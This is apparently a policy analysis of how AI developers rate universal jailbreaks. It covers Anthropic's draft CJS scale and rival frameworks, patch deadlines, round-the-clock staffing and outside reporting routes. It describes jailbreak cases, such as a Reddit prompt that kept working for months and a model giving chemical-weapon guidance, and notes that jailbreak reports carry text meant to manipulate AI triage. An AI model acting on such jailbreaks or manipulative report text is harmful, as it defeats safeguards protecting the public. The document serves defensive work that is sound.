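- breadth: how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of it

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert attack code but needs days of clever prompting can therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

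Anthropic gives a jailbreak the top score of 4 for capability gain if misuse would have severe consequences and the answers either match an expert's work or greatly speed up an expert. Unreliable answers lower the score because the attacker still needs expertise to sort them, for example to pick out the two real flaws in a list of 50. A jailbreak that works on just one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. A technique gets the top score for discoverability if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

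The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores is consistent with this if each point multiplies the risk. For example, if one point on any axis tripled the risk, three extra points would mean 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the risk. A score of 0 for capability gain makes the rating CJS-0 regardless of the other scores, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker no added capability is no more useful against many targets.

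The calculated level is a minimum. Judgement may raise it but never lower it, and Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- one of the answers is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software
- no fix is available soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch
- the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other flaws that are still open

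CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent in 2025 worked only because of such a combination.

The lack of a quick fix is an unusual reason to raise a severity rating because it depends partly on the developer's own abilities. It is still sensible, since a jailbreak that works for two months helps attackers more than the same jailbreak fixed after two days. But staff would have to predict the repair time before they fully understood the flaw. If they expected three days and the repair took six weeks, their first rating would have been too low.

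Giving higher-rated jailbreaks shorter deadlines could leave the least time for the flaws that are hardest to repair. A short deadline for such a flaw makes sense only if it applies to an interim mitigation, such as blocking far more coding requests until engineers finish a redesign.

### Log4Shell and an invented universal jailbreak

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that much other software relies on. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month and assumes no other tool or model could, so the capability gain is high. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, which keeps the total down. But the rater could still raise the level, because Anthropic's reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find flaw in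 widely used software.

If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner already detects it. The capability gain and the CJS level are both 0. The model would have done the same thing before scanners could detect Log4Shell, but attackers now have other ways to find it.

That is a good way to judge a particular answer, but it can mislead when the answer is the only evidence about a technique, as with Amazon's report on Fable 5. A technique that gets a model to find Log4Shell today might also get it to find an unknown flaw, so raters need to try the technique on harder code before they score its capability gain at zero.

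A jailbreak's severity rating can also fall even if the developer hasn't fixed it. If other companies' models become able to do what the jailbreak unlocks, the capability gain shrinks, and a developer that has been slow to fix the jailbreak may no longer have to hurry.

Suppose a researcher spends four months writing a one-paragraph prompt that gets a leading model to help with almost any kind of hacking. She reports it only to the developer. Three weeks later, a stranger who independently wrote nearly the same prompt posts it on a forum.

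| Axis | While she keeps it confidential | After the stranger posts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because the model works at an expert's level | 4 |
| Breadth | High, because it works on many kinds of attack | High |
| Ease of weaponization | High, because it usually works on the first try | High |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Once the invented jailbreak is on the forum, it closely resembles this example, so it should also be rated CJS-4. Its total was lower while the researcher kept it confidential, and its level might have been lower too.

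The score of 0 for discoverability gives too much weight to her silence. Somebody else could still find the same method, and the developer had no way of knowing during those three weeks whether an attacker already had. The rule also gives impatient researchers a reason to publish, because publication raises the rating. It would be safer to score discoverability by how hard the method would be for another skilled person to find, and to give little weight to confidentiality.

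### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

There is no known published limit, in hours or days, on how long a universal jailbreak may stay unfixed. A company might have an internal target, or one in a little-noticed document. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that even established testers get no guarantee that a developer will act on a particular finding.

The closest thing to a time limit is a promise Anthropic made on 30 June, two days before it published the draft scale. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". The promise sets no deadline for finishing. It also covers only preliminary mitigations, so Anthropic could keep it by widening the safety margin and then take months over the patch.

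The promise takes effect only once someone has confirmed how severe the jailbreak is, which takes more work than confirming that it functions. To score capability gain, for example, staff have to find out what other models can do. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and other partners. A company could take two weeks to confirm a jailbreak's severity, begin a mitigation within an hour of confirming it, and still keep this promise.

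Anthropic also doesn't say which CJS level its promise for the most severe jailbreaks applies to. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause a devastating impact on power grids or banks. The public prompt that Anthropic rates CJS-4 is dangerous before anyone attacks a bank with it. If the promise covers every CJS-4 jailbreak, Anthropic would have to act as soon as it confirmed the rating, but if it covers only cases like the power grid example, the damage would have begun before the promise applied. Anthropic should say which jailbreaks the promise covers.

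Anthropic also said that day that it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to "quickly" investigate and triage significant jailbreaks and notify government officials about them, and to share the resulting safeguards with those officials for independent testing. These steps could shorten the time before a repair starts and help outsiders check the result, but "quickly" does not set a deadline.

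OpenAI has given exact times for other safety work. In August 2026, it described a monitoring system designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by its own models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says OpenAI will tell the public about such incidents within six business days if they are straightforward and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, while complex cases can take longer.

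| Statement from 2026 | Time limit | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks | "Immediately" after confirming severity | The start of an interim mitigation | Voluntary commitment |
| Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and notify government | "Quickly" | Investigation and notice | Voluntary commitment |
| Anthropic is creating a team to monitor reports | None | Receiving reports at any hour | Plan under way |
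| OpenAI's monitoring will issue alerts | 30 minutes from detection | Conduct of its own models | Design target |
| OpenAI will disclose incidents | 6 or 12 business days, longer if complex | Telling the public | Stated procedure |

The six or 12 days OpenAI gives are for publishing an account of an incident, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause, so they are not deadlines for fixing jailbreaks. One incident it disclosed involved an unreleased model writing jailbreak-like instructions into 27 of its own summaries, but that was a fault in the model's behaviour rather than a jailbreak.

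OpenAI's disclosure schedule, which has fixed limits for ordinary cases and an exception for difficult ones, could be a model for responding to jailbreaks. Publishing an account is easier to promise than a repair, since a company largely controls when it publishes but can't be sure how soon it will find a patch. However, a developer also largely controls how soon it tests a report, applies an interim mitigation and informs its cloud partners. It could promise to do each of these within a set number of hours without promising that every patch will succeed.

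### CNAS's axes and the Frontier Model Forum's

A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a framework much closer to Anthropic's.

| What the rater asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much danger does it add? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
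| How many things does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Does it work through long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

Depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working, is the most useful addition to a severity rating. CNAS distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a conversation, or through a long task that the model does by itself. With Fable 5, UK AISI went within days from a single-answer jailbreak to one that lasted through a long task, so a rating made on the first afternoon could have been out of date by the end of the week. Raters should consider both what a jailbreak does when it is reported and how far a skilled attacker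 could soon extend it.

CNAS also measures universality across unrelated domains, so a prompt that unlocks help with both hacking and biological weapons would rank above one that unlocks only hacking. Under Anthropic's draft, the help with biological weapons would not count. For diffusion, CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt. This affects how fast a developer needs to respond, because anyone can paste a prompt, but an attacker with only a description must still get the technique to work.

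CNAS wants the government to match its response to these ratings. It lists measures ranging from a patch to closing public access, with wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks for users in between. It also suggests helping likely targets strengthen their own defences, which could reduce the harm until a repair is finished. It calls for a "stronger, swifter response" to higher risks. However, it doesn't propose a number of days or explain how to combine the four judgements into one rating.

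According to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets a 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards. A developer can measure this by running the same tasks with and without the safeguards, much as OpenAI did when it tested a jailbroken GPT-5.6 on CyberGym. A 0 means an attacker could do as well with other tools. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a 0 still needs attention under a platform's ordinary policies.

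Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework is meant to help organisations prioritise fixes, but neither she nor Ferreira mentions a deadline for any rating. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Whether deadlines should depend on severity

Developers have good reasons to treat some jailbreaks as more urgent than others. Each patch takes staff time and may block additional harmless requests. If one deadline applied to all jailbreaks, a short one would push developers to release crude patches for trivial jailbreaks, and a long one would leave dangerous jailbreaks unfixed for too long.

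The draft scale gives a rough idea of how steeply deadlines should fall as severity rises. Suppose harm equals seriousness multiplied by the number of days a jailbreak stays open, and a developer wants to allow the same harm at every level. If each level is three times as serious as the one below it, each deadline should be a third as long as the one for the level below. The table starts from an invented limit of three days for CJS-4. Anthropic has not proposed any of these deadlines.

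| Level | If each level is three times as serious | If each level is five times as serious |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-4 | 3 days | 3 days |
| CJS-3 | 9 days | 15 days |
| CJS-2 | 27 days | 75 days |
| CJS-1 | 81 days | 375 days |

"Several times" could mean three or five, and at the lowest level the choice changes the deadline from under three months to over a year. A company that wanted to use the scale to set deadlines would have to define its levels more precisely.

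Harm also grows unevenly over time. Two days of access matter less to a slow bioweapons project than to a hacker, who may get what they need in the first hour. Hacking jailbreaks therefore need faster interim mitigations than biological ones of similar overall severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to produce equivalents for other catastrophic risks.

For years the US federal government set deadlines for fixing software flaws mainly by their scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Anthropic modelled its jailbreak scale on CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research showing that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A high score does not mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw, or that attackers can reach the affected system.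 The government has now replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure known as SSVC.

Resilient Cyber also describes a system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based approach needs. So evidence that people are using a jailbreak should affect the deadline for fixing it as much as its severity does.

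Anthropic's draft avoids some of CVSS's problems, because it compares a jailbreak with existing tools and considers how easily attackers can find it. But none of its four axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak. The developer of a hosted model can look for such use, because the attacks pass through its own servers. Anthropic's staff could search Fable's 30 days of logs for a newly reported technique. A match from an unknown account should shorten the deadline immediately. Finding no matches would be less informative, because attackers may have disguised their requests or used the method before the logs begin.

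The same jailbreak can do more damage in one product than in another. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not just by the technique. A developer cannot easily give each customer a separate deadline for fixing the same classifier, but it could base the overall deadline on the most exposed product and temporarily restrict that product first.

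Developers also need a rule for setting deadlines when a rating changes. Suppose a developer rates the researcher's confidential jailbreak CJS-3 and has nine days to fix it on the threefold schedule. On day five the stranger posts the method, which raises the rating to CJS-4 and shortens the limit to three days. If the new limit runs from the original report, the developer missed it two days before the post appeared. Running it from the post is fairer and gives the developer until day eight, but the developer should apply an interim mitigation on day five because anyone can now copy the prompt.

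### Who should do the rating

If a lower rating brings a longer deadline, a developer has a reason to rate low. On the threefold schedule, lowering a jailbreak from CJS-4 to CJS-3 gives the developer six more days. Scoring the capability gain at zero removes the deadline. The draft's rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't prevent this, because the developer can score the axes low to begin with.

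Reputation adds to the temptation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Outsiders have interests too, since a researcher may want credit or a bounty, and a rival company may want to make a competitor look careless.

The Fable 5 case shows how much can depend on one score, the capability gain. Anthropic's evidence suggested the gain was at or near zero, while the officials' view implied it was high. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the officials would still have disagreed, but they would have known to test whether the technique got more from Fable 5 than attackers could get elsewhere.

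CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for answering such questions. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on models across the industry, and assess the risk. Testing across the industry would help because a developer can choose comparisons that make a jailbreak of its own model look harmless. But the government is not a neutral judge of every company. It was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5, so Anthropic would have had reason to distrust a rating from the same administration. CNAS also sets no time limit for the assessment, and a slow assessment would delay any response that depended on it.

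Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to eventually rate severity and publish how long each model's fixes took. Until one exists, they want developers to publish rating criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Ideally, researchers who disagree with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. Only the company's leadership could override that expert, and each override would be counted in published statistics. A determined company could still rate severity too low, but people could see if it did so repeatedly.

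Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale will lack credibility if the companies whose models it covers maintain it. It would prefer that an organisation with wider membership, such as the security non-profit OWASP, do so. That objection applies to the Frontier Model Forum's framework, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum.

An outside rater is probably too slow for the first hours, and the developer already has the logs, the model and the engineers. A workable arrangement would have the developer rate the jailbreak within a fixed number of hours and an outsider review the rating afterwards. Once staff had reproduced the jailbreak, they would assign it the highest severity level consistent with the evidence until the review was complete. Requiring them to reproduce it first would keep hoaxes from triggering restrictions. Harmless users would sometimes be blocked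 unnecessarily for a few days, but a developer would no longer gain time by prolonging a dispute over the rating.

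## Staffing and on-call cover

A developer can rate and repair jailbreaks quickly only if the right people are available, including at night and at weekends. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was "creating a team" to monitor its key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The announcement did not include a headcount, a start date or a list of the channels. It also did not specify whether the team could act on a report or only pass it on.

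Anthropic runs its bounty for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, and it opened a second programme there for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives an email address for jailbreak reports. A team that watches only these channels could miss a jailbreak posted on a forum.

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's hacking safeguards. It did not say how many people this involved. Extra staff can build and test better classifiers before a launch, but they help with repairs afterwards only if enough of them stay on and some agree to be on call.

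### On-call work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic advertised for an *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement* to run its existing on-call programme for enforcement, the work of reviewing misuse and acting against accounts that break its rules. The manager would organise the rotas, write instructions for whoever is on duty and automate repetitive work so that "a small team" can cover more. The job includes weekend cover when assigned.

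OpenAI has a team that handles urgent safety cases 24 hours a day. According to the job advert *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, its analysts work rotating shifts that include nights, weekends and holidays, and they manage incidents as well as receive them. The advert does not mention jailbreak reports. The analysts could presumably alert the dedicated team that patches jailbreaks under OpenAI's rapid remediation protocol, but the advert does not describe that link. OpenAI's abuse investigators also take occasional turns in an incident response role, assessing threats, reducing harm and briefing senior leaders.

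The job adverts show that both companies expect some safety staff to work outside office hours, but they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone responds in practice.

Google's *Being On-Call* gives much more detailed guidance, though it covers outages in services such as Search and Gmail rather than jailbreaks. The site reliability engineers who keep these services running share the on-call work. An engineer on call must usually be ready to start within five minutes for the most urgent services and within 30 minutes for others.

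### Who has to be available

A short patch time depends on people in four roles.

The first person to see a report has to separate real jailbreaks from mistakes and hoaxes, usually by trying the method. This takes some skill with language models but not much knowledge of weapons or hacking. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. If a report lacks it, the responder may have to message the reporter and wait overnight for an answer.

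A domain expert then judges the answers. A model can produce a convincing recipe that would never work, or attack code that fails on any real system, and a generalist may be unable to tell. In *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), Anthropic required knowledge of areas such as offensive techniques, malware analysis or writing exploits, and warned that the analyst might have to respond at weekends and on holidays. The analyst would mainly review suspicious accounts and conversations, but judging a jailbreak takes the same knowledge. A hacking expert can't judge answers about virology, so a company that guards several fields needs several experts.

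Engineers have to retrain the classifier, test it and release it. If different people train classifiers and manage releases, the company needs both groups.

Finally, someone needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the model. This can interrupt paying customers' work, and at many companies the decision would go to a senior executive. Anthropic's incident response manager would frame such decisions and coordinate the legal, policy, product and communications teams, but the job advert doesn't name who makes them. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within about five hours of the government's directive in June, but its leaders had been talking to officials all day, so the case doesn't show how long it would take to reach them at night.

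### Watching a channel around the clock

Suppose the bookshop whose AI assistant reveals the endings of detective novels hires a night clerk to read complaints. At midnight, a customer writes that a certain paragraph gets the assistant to reveal any ending, and the clerk confirms that it works. If the clerk can't switch off the assistant and the only person who can change its filter is asleep with her phone off, the clerk can only leave a note for the morning.

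The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says of AI incidents in general that receiving reports is "not the same as having the capacity to act on them". The Forum recommends designated staff, written response plans and escalation procedures tested in advance. It also says response capacity should match the number and severity of the incidents a company expects.

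Anthropic's promise to mitigate the worst jailbreaks immediately also depends on on-call cover. If nobody qualified to confirm a jailbreak's severity works at weekends, one reported on Saturday would not be mitigated until Monday.

### How many people a rota needs

A week has 168 hours, so having someone awake and on watch at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, before absences. If leave, holidays, sickness and training take up seven weeks a year, each person works 1,800 hours and the company needs about 4.9 people, so it would have to hire five.

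On-call cover takes less staff time than round-the-clock shifts because the person can sleep until an alert arrives. Google limits on-call work to 25% of an engineer's time and assumes that two engineers are on call at once. A team at a single site therefore needs at least eight people, each on call for one week in four. For a team split between two sites, Google considers six people at each site a reasonable minimum. Keeping two people awake on shift at all times would take almost ten full-time staff, whereas Google's eight on-call engineers have at least three-quarters of their time for other work.

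Applying these rules to jailbreaks gives a rough minimum staffing level for a company that guards against both biological and hacking misuse. The choice of which roles need a backup is illustrative.

| Role | Cover | People in the rota | Equivalent full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing reports | One person awake at all hours | 5 | 5 |
| Biology expert | One on call | 4 | 1 |
| Hacking expert | One on call | 4 | 1 |
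| Classifier and release engineers | Two on call | 8 | 2 |
| Manager who can restrict the model | One on call | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 25 | 10 |

Anthropic has told reporters that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), so it could probably fill these rotas, but a smaller developer might struggle to. The minimum also leaves little slack, because if one person in a rota of four resigns, the other three are each on call every third week, which exceeds Google's limit.

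*Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, a blog post based on experience at companies with offices in California and Europe, recommends six to nine people at each site. It suggests that Europe cover 7:00 to 19:00 and California 10:00 to 22:00, both in local time. Because of the nine-hour time difference, these shifts cover the whole day and nobody works past 22:00.

### A report at 22:00 on a Friday

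In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a universal jailbreak for hacking, with the full prompt, at 22:00 on a Friday. Reproducing it takes an hour, and a hacking expert needs two more to judge the answers. After the expert's verdict, a manager takes half an hour to restrict the model by sending riskier coding requests to a weaker one. Engineers start on a patch at the same time and need six hours to prepare it, including 40 minutes to train the classifier and two hours to evaluate it. Releasing the patch to every product takes 48 hours, and the company's ordinary reliability engineers watch for problems overnight.

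The table compares three kinds of cover. Office hours start at 9:00 on Monday, and staff finish the patch that day even if they have to stay late.

| Stage completed | Office hours only | Channel watched, everyone else in office hours | Full cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | Friday 22:00 | Friday 22:00 | Friday 22:00 |
| Jailbreak reproduced | Monday 10:00 | Friday 23:00 | Friday 23:00 |
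| Severity confirmed | Monday 12:00 | Monday 11:00 | Saturday 1:00 |
| Model restricted | Monday 12:30 | Monday 11:30 | Saturday 1:30 |
| Patch ready | Monday 18:00 | Monday 17:00 | Saturday 7:00 |
| Patch on every product | Wednesday 18:00 | Wednesday 17:00 | Monday 7:00 |
| Patch time | 116 hours | 115 hours | 57 hours |

If staff only cover office hours, nobody reads the report for 59 hours, about half the patch time. Having someone watch the reporting channel outside those hours saves only one hour, because even after they reproduce the jailbreak, no expert is available to work on it until after the weekend.

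Full cover halves the patch time and makes the release the longest stage, at 84% of the total. Adding more people to the rota would make little further difference. If the company could release a patch in six hours instead of 48, the patch time would be 15 hours with full cover and 74 hours with office-hours cover.

The time until the model is restricted falls far more, from 62.5 hours to 3.5. An attacker who learned of the jailbreak on Friday night would have only a few hours to use it instead of the whole weekend. For hacking, where one answer can do serious damage, this is the best reason to pay for night cover.

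A company could restrict the model even sooner, and for less money, by letting the person who watches the channel apply a restriction that managers have approved in advance. In the example, the restriction could start at 23:30 on Friday, without waiting for the expert. But if the jailbreak turned out to be trivial and the expert didn't look at it until Monday morning, programmers would have lost the stronger model unnecessarily for about 60 hours. An expert on call, whose main job at night would then be to lift unneeded restrictions, would reduce that to about an hour and a half.

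The engineers could also wait until morning once the restriction is in place. If they started at 8:00 on Saturday instead of 1:00, the patch would reach every product seven hours later. That short delay is worth accepting so that rested people change a system that checks every customer's requests. Google warns that stress pushes on-call engineers towards quick, habitual reactions when a complex failure calls for careful thought.

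The blog post on rotas advises companies to set only targets they have the staff to meet. In this example, a company that promised to patch universal jailbreaks within 72 hours would meet that deadline with full cover but miss it by almost two days with office-hours cover. It would miss a 24-hour deadline either way because of the release.

### False alarms and tired staff

A public reporting channel attracts many reports that don't matter. If 20 arrive each day and the person on watch refers two of them to the hacking expert, the expert gets about 60 calls a month. If only one serious jailbreak appears each month, only one of those calls justifies waking the expert.

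Google has found that an incident takes six hours on average, including follow-up work, so it allows at most two in a 12-hour shift and wants most shifts to have none. It also warns that frequent low-priority alerts can make engineers pay less attention to serious ones. An expert woken by 59 false alarms may well look less carefully at the sixtieth call. An AI developer could set a stricter rule for waking people, such as requiring that a reported jailbreak be shown to work on several different harmful tasks, but it will then sometimes not deal with a real jailbreak until morning.

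Night work harms people's health, which is one reason Google prefers teams at two sites. Google's *On-Call* describes the aim as covering critical services without ever sacrificing an engineer's health. Google compensates on-call staff with money or time off and caps that compensation, partly so that nobody takes on too much on-call work. Safety staff may also see disturbing material, as Anthropic and OpenAI both warn applicants.

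Too little on-call work also causes problems, because engineers get out of practice. Google wants each engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter and to rehearse failures between turns. Serious jailbreaks are rare enough that a response team might go months without one. Developers could run unannounced drills using jailbreaks from their own testing, including some on a Friday night, and these would show how long each stage of the response takes.

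### Scarce experts

Salaries suggest how hard these experts are to find. In July 2026 Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent particular kinds of misuse, with separate posts for fields such as chemicals and explosives or radiological and nuclear harms. Most paid in the middle to upper $200,000s. Anthropic offered $285,000 to $330,000 for the hacking analyst, and OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. At roughly $300,000 each, the ten full-time jobs in the illustrative rota would cost about $3 million a year in salaries. A company that pays these rates can probably afford that, but it may not find four virologists who also understand language models and are willing to take calls in the middle of the night.

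A developer also has to give on-call staff enough work during the day. USENIX, a computing association, published an article questioning whether reliability teams would have enough work to justify their size without on-call duty. Such teams often ended up covering several services, some so different that being on call for all of them was mentally taxing. If a safety team had its chemist cover nuclear questions at night, it would save a salary but get worse judgements than a nuclear specialist would give.

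A developer short of biologists could have them on call only during the day, including weekends. A delay until morning usually matters less for slow biological weapons projects than for hacking. If a biology jailbreak looked serious, the person on duty could still restrict the model overnight.

### What automated triage can take over

Software can do much of the first hour's work. It can run a submitted prompt against the current model on a standard set of harmful questions, discard prompts that don't work and group reports that use the same trick. Anthropic used an automatic grader in its public jailbreak challenge. It wants its incident response manager to work with engineers on automating repetitive on-call work, and lists experience in automating triage as an advantage.

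Automation could also help staff find out whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of building a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of the company's products. If it works, it might search logs for a newly reported technique while the expert is still getting to a computer. The goal does not include repairing classifiers.

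Automatic testing works best when the reporter supplies the exact prompt. A person may still have to test attacks that are vaguely described or require a long conversation. Jailbreak reports contain text written to manipulate AI models, so an AI system that reads them could be manipulated into dismissing a report or imposing a needless restriction. A developer could limit the damage by having a person check a sample of rejected reports and by making automatic restrictions temporary.

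People would still make the hardest judgements for now. An automatic grader can compare an answer with a known one, but a jailbreak is most dangerous when it produces something new, such as a flaw nobody has seen before. Software could narrow the 20 daily reports to one or two that work, so the expert would be disturbed much less at night, and it could apply a mild restriction that managers approved in advance. But a person should decide whether to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on, so someone with that authority should still be reachable at 22:00 on a Friday.

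## Reports from outside researchers and the deadlines they can set

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), the company behind the Grok models. He emailed xAI's address for reporting safety problems and attached screenshots of several harmful answers. One, which he had partly redacted, gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply.

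This is one side's account, and xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him. But suppose xAI had promised to patch universal jailbreaks within 72 hours of confirming them. If nobody read the email, xAI could have left the jailbreak open for a year without breaking that promise, because nobody would have confirmed it. A deadline counted from the report's arrival would have been harder to avoid, because the automated reply recorded when the email came in. A developer that limits its patch time therefore needs to count from when it receives a report and give outsiders a reporting channel they can find.

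### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Anthropic and several other companies signed voluntary White House commitments that include helping outsiders report vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The reporting routes they offer differ widely. The table shows these routes as of August 2026, based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description and some details from Anthropic's own policies.

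| Developer and subject | Route | Who can use it | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons | Paid bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Unpaid programme on HackerOne | Anyone | Findings, once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Email address | Anyone | No clear terms |
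| OpenAI, CBRN weapons | Paid bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Nothing without consent |
| Google | Feedback button and legal form inside the product | Any user | No clear terms |
| Meta | No dedicated route | – | – |
| xAI | Email address | Anyone | No clear terms |

The two paid bounties have the strictest terms. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic grades submissions at its sole discretion. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

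Such terms prevent a researcher from setting a deadline. If a participant knows that a jailbreak has gone unfixed for two months, she can complain to the company but can't tell anyone else. The public knows that Anthropic fixed some privately reported jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

A jailbreak should stay secret until it is fixed, since a leak could help someone trying to build a weapon. Even after a fix, the full prompt might help attackers find a variant that still works. But neither danger justifies hiding the dates of the report and the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public.

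Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking shows that a developer can accept reports on looser terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and researchers may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. They want similar programmes for other dangers and from other developers.

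They also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose Responsible Disclosure Policy invites jailbreak reports by email. However, the policy does not cover adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Its promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith therefore may not apply to somebody who emails a jailbreak. That person has probably also broken Anthropic's usage rules by asking for harmful answers.

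The wider reporting system has similar gaps. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports. Only two, one of them Google's, asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which a developer needs to know to decide whether a fix can wait.

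### Google's case for leaving jailbreaks out

Google's bug bounty programme pays for reports of security flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to collect reports of them through its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The retraining experiments by Peng and colleagues support this. Google has a point about deeper flaws, such as the one that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. But an early report is more valuable when the repair is slow, because it lets Google restrict the most exposed features while its engineers work on a fix.

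The reporting options inside Google's products are poor substitutes. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they could not explain the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement after using the feedback button, and the legal form carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. An engineer who received such a report would see one bad answer and might block only that answer.

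### How long known jailbreaks keep working

Two studies suggest that some developers leave widely known jailbreaks usable for a long time. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, May 2025), a short paper from Ben-Gurion University, describes testing a jailbreak that somebody had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many leading models. The researchers then developed a broader version that worked on nearly all the models they tried.

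When outside researchers reported their jailbreak findings to several large providers, some did not answer. Others replied that their bounties did not cover jailbreaks and suggested different channels.

Seven months is more than 20 times the upper end of Anthropic's estimate of one to ten days, but the two figures measure different things. The Reddit post started a period of exposure, but it was not a report to any developer, so it can't be used to calculate a patch time. A developer that watches forums should arguably treat a public post as a report, because attackers can read it too. A promise that counts only formal reports would not cover these public jailbreaks, which are the easiest to copy.

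Fire and colleagues also did not name the models that failed or publish success rates, so readers cannot use the paper to judge individual companies. Their method unlocked answers to almost any question, and developers guard most topics much less heavily than biological weapons. The results predate the stricter classifiers that Anthropic introduced that month.

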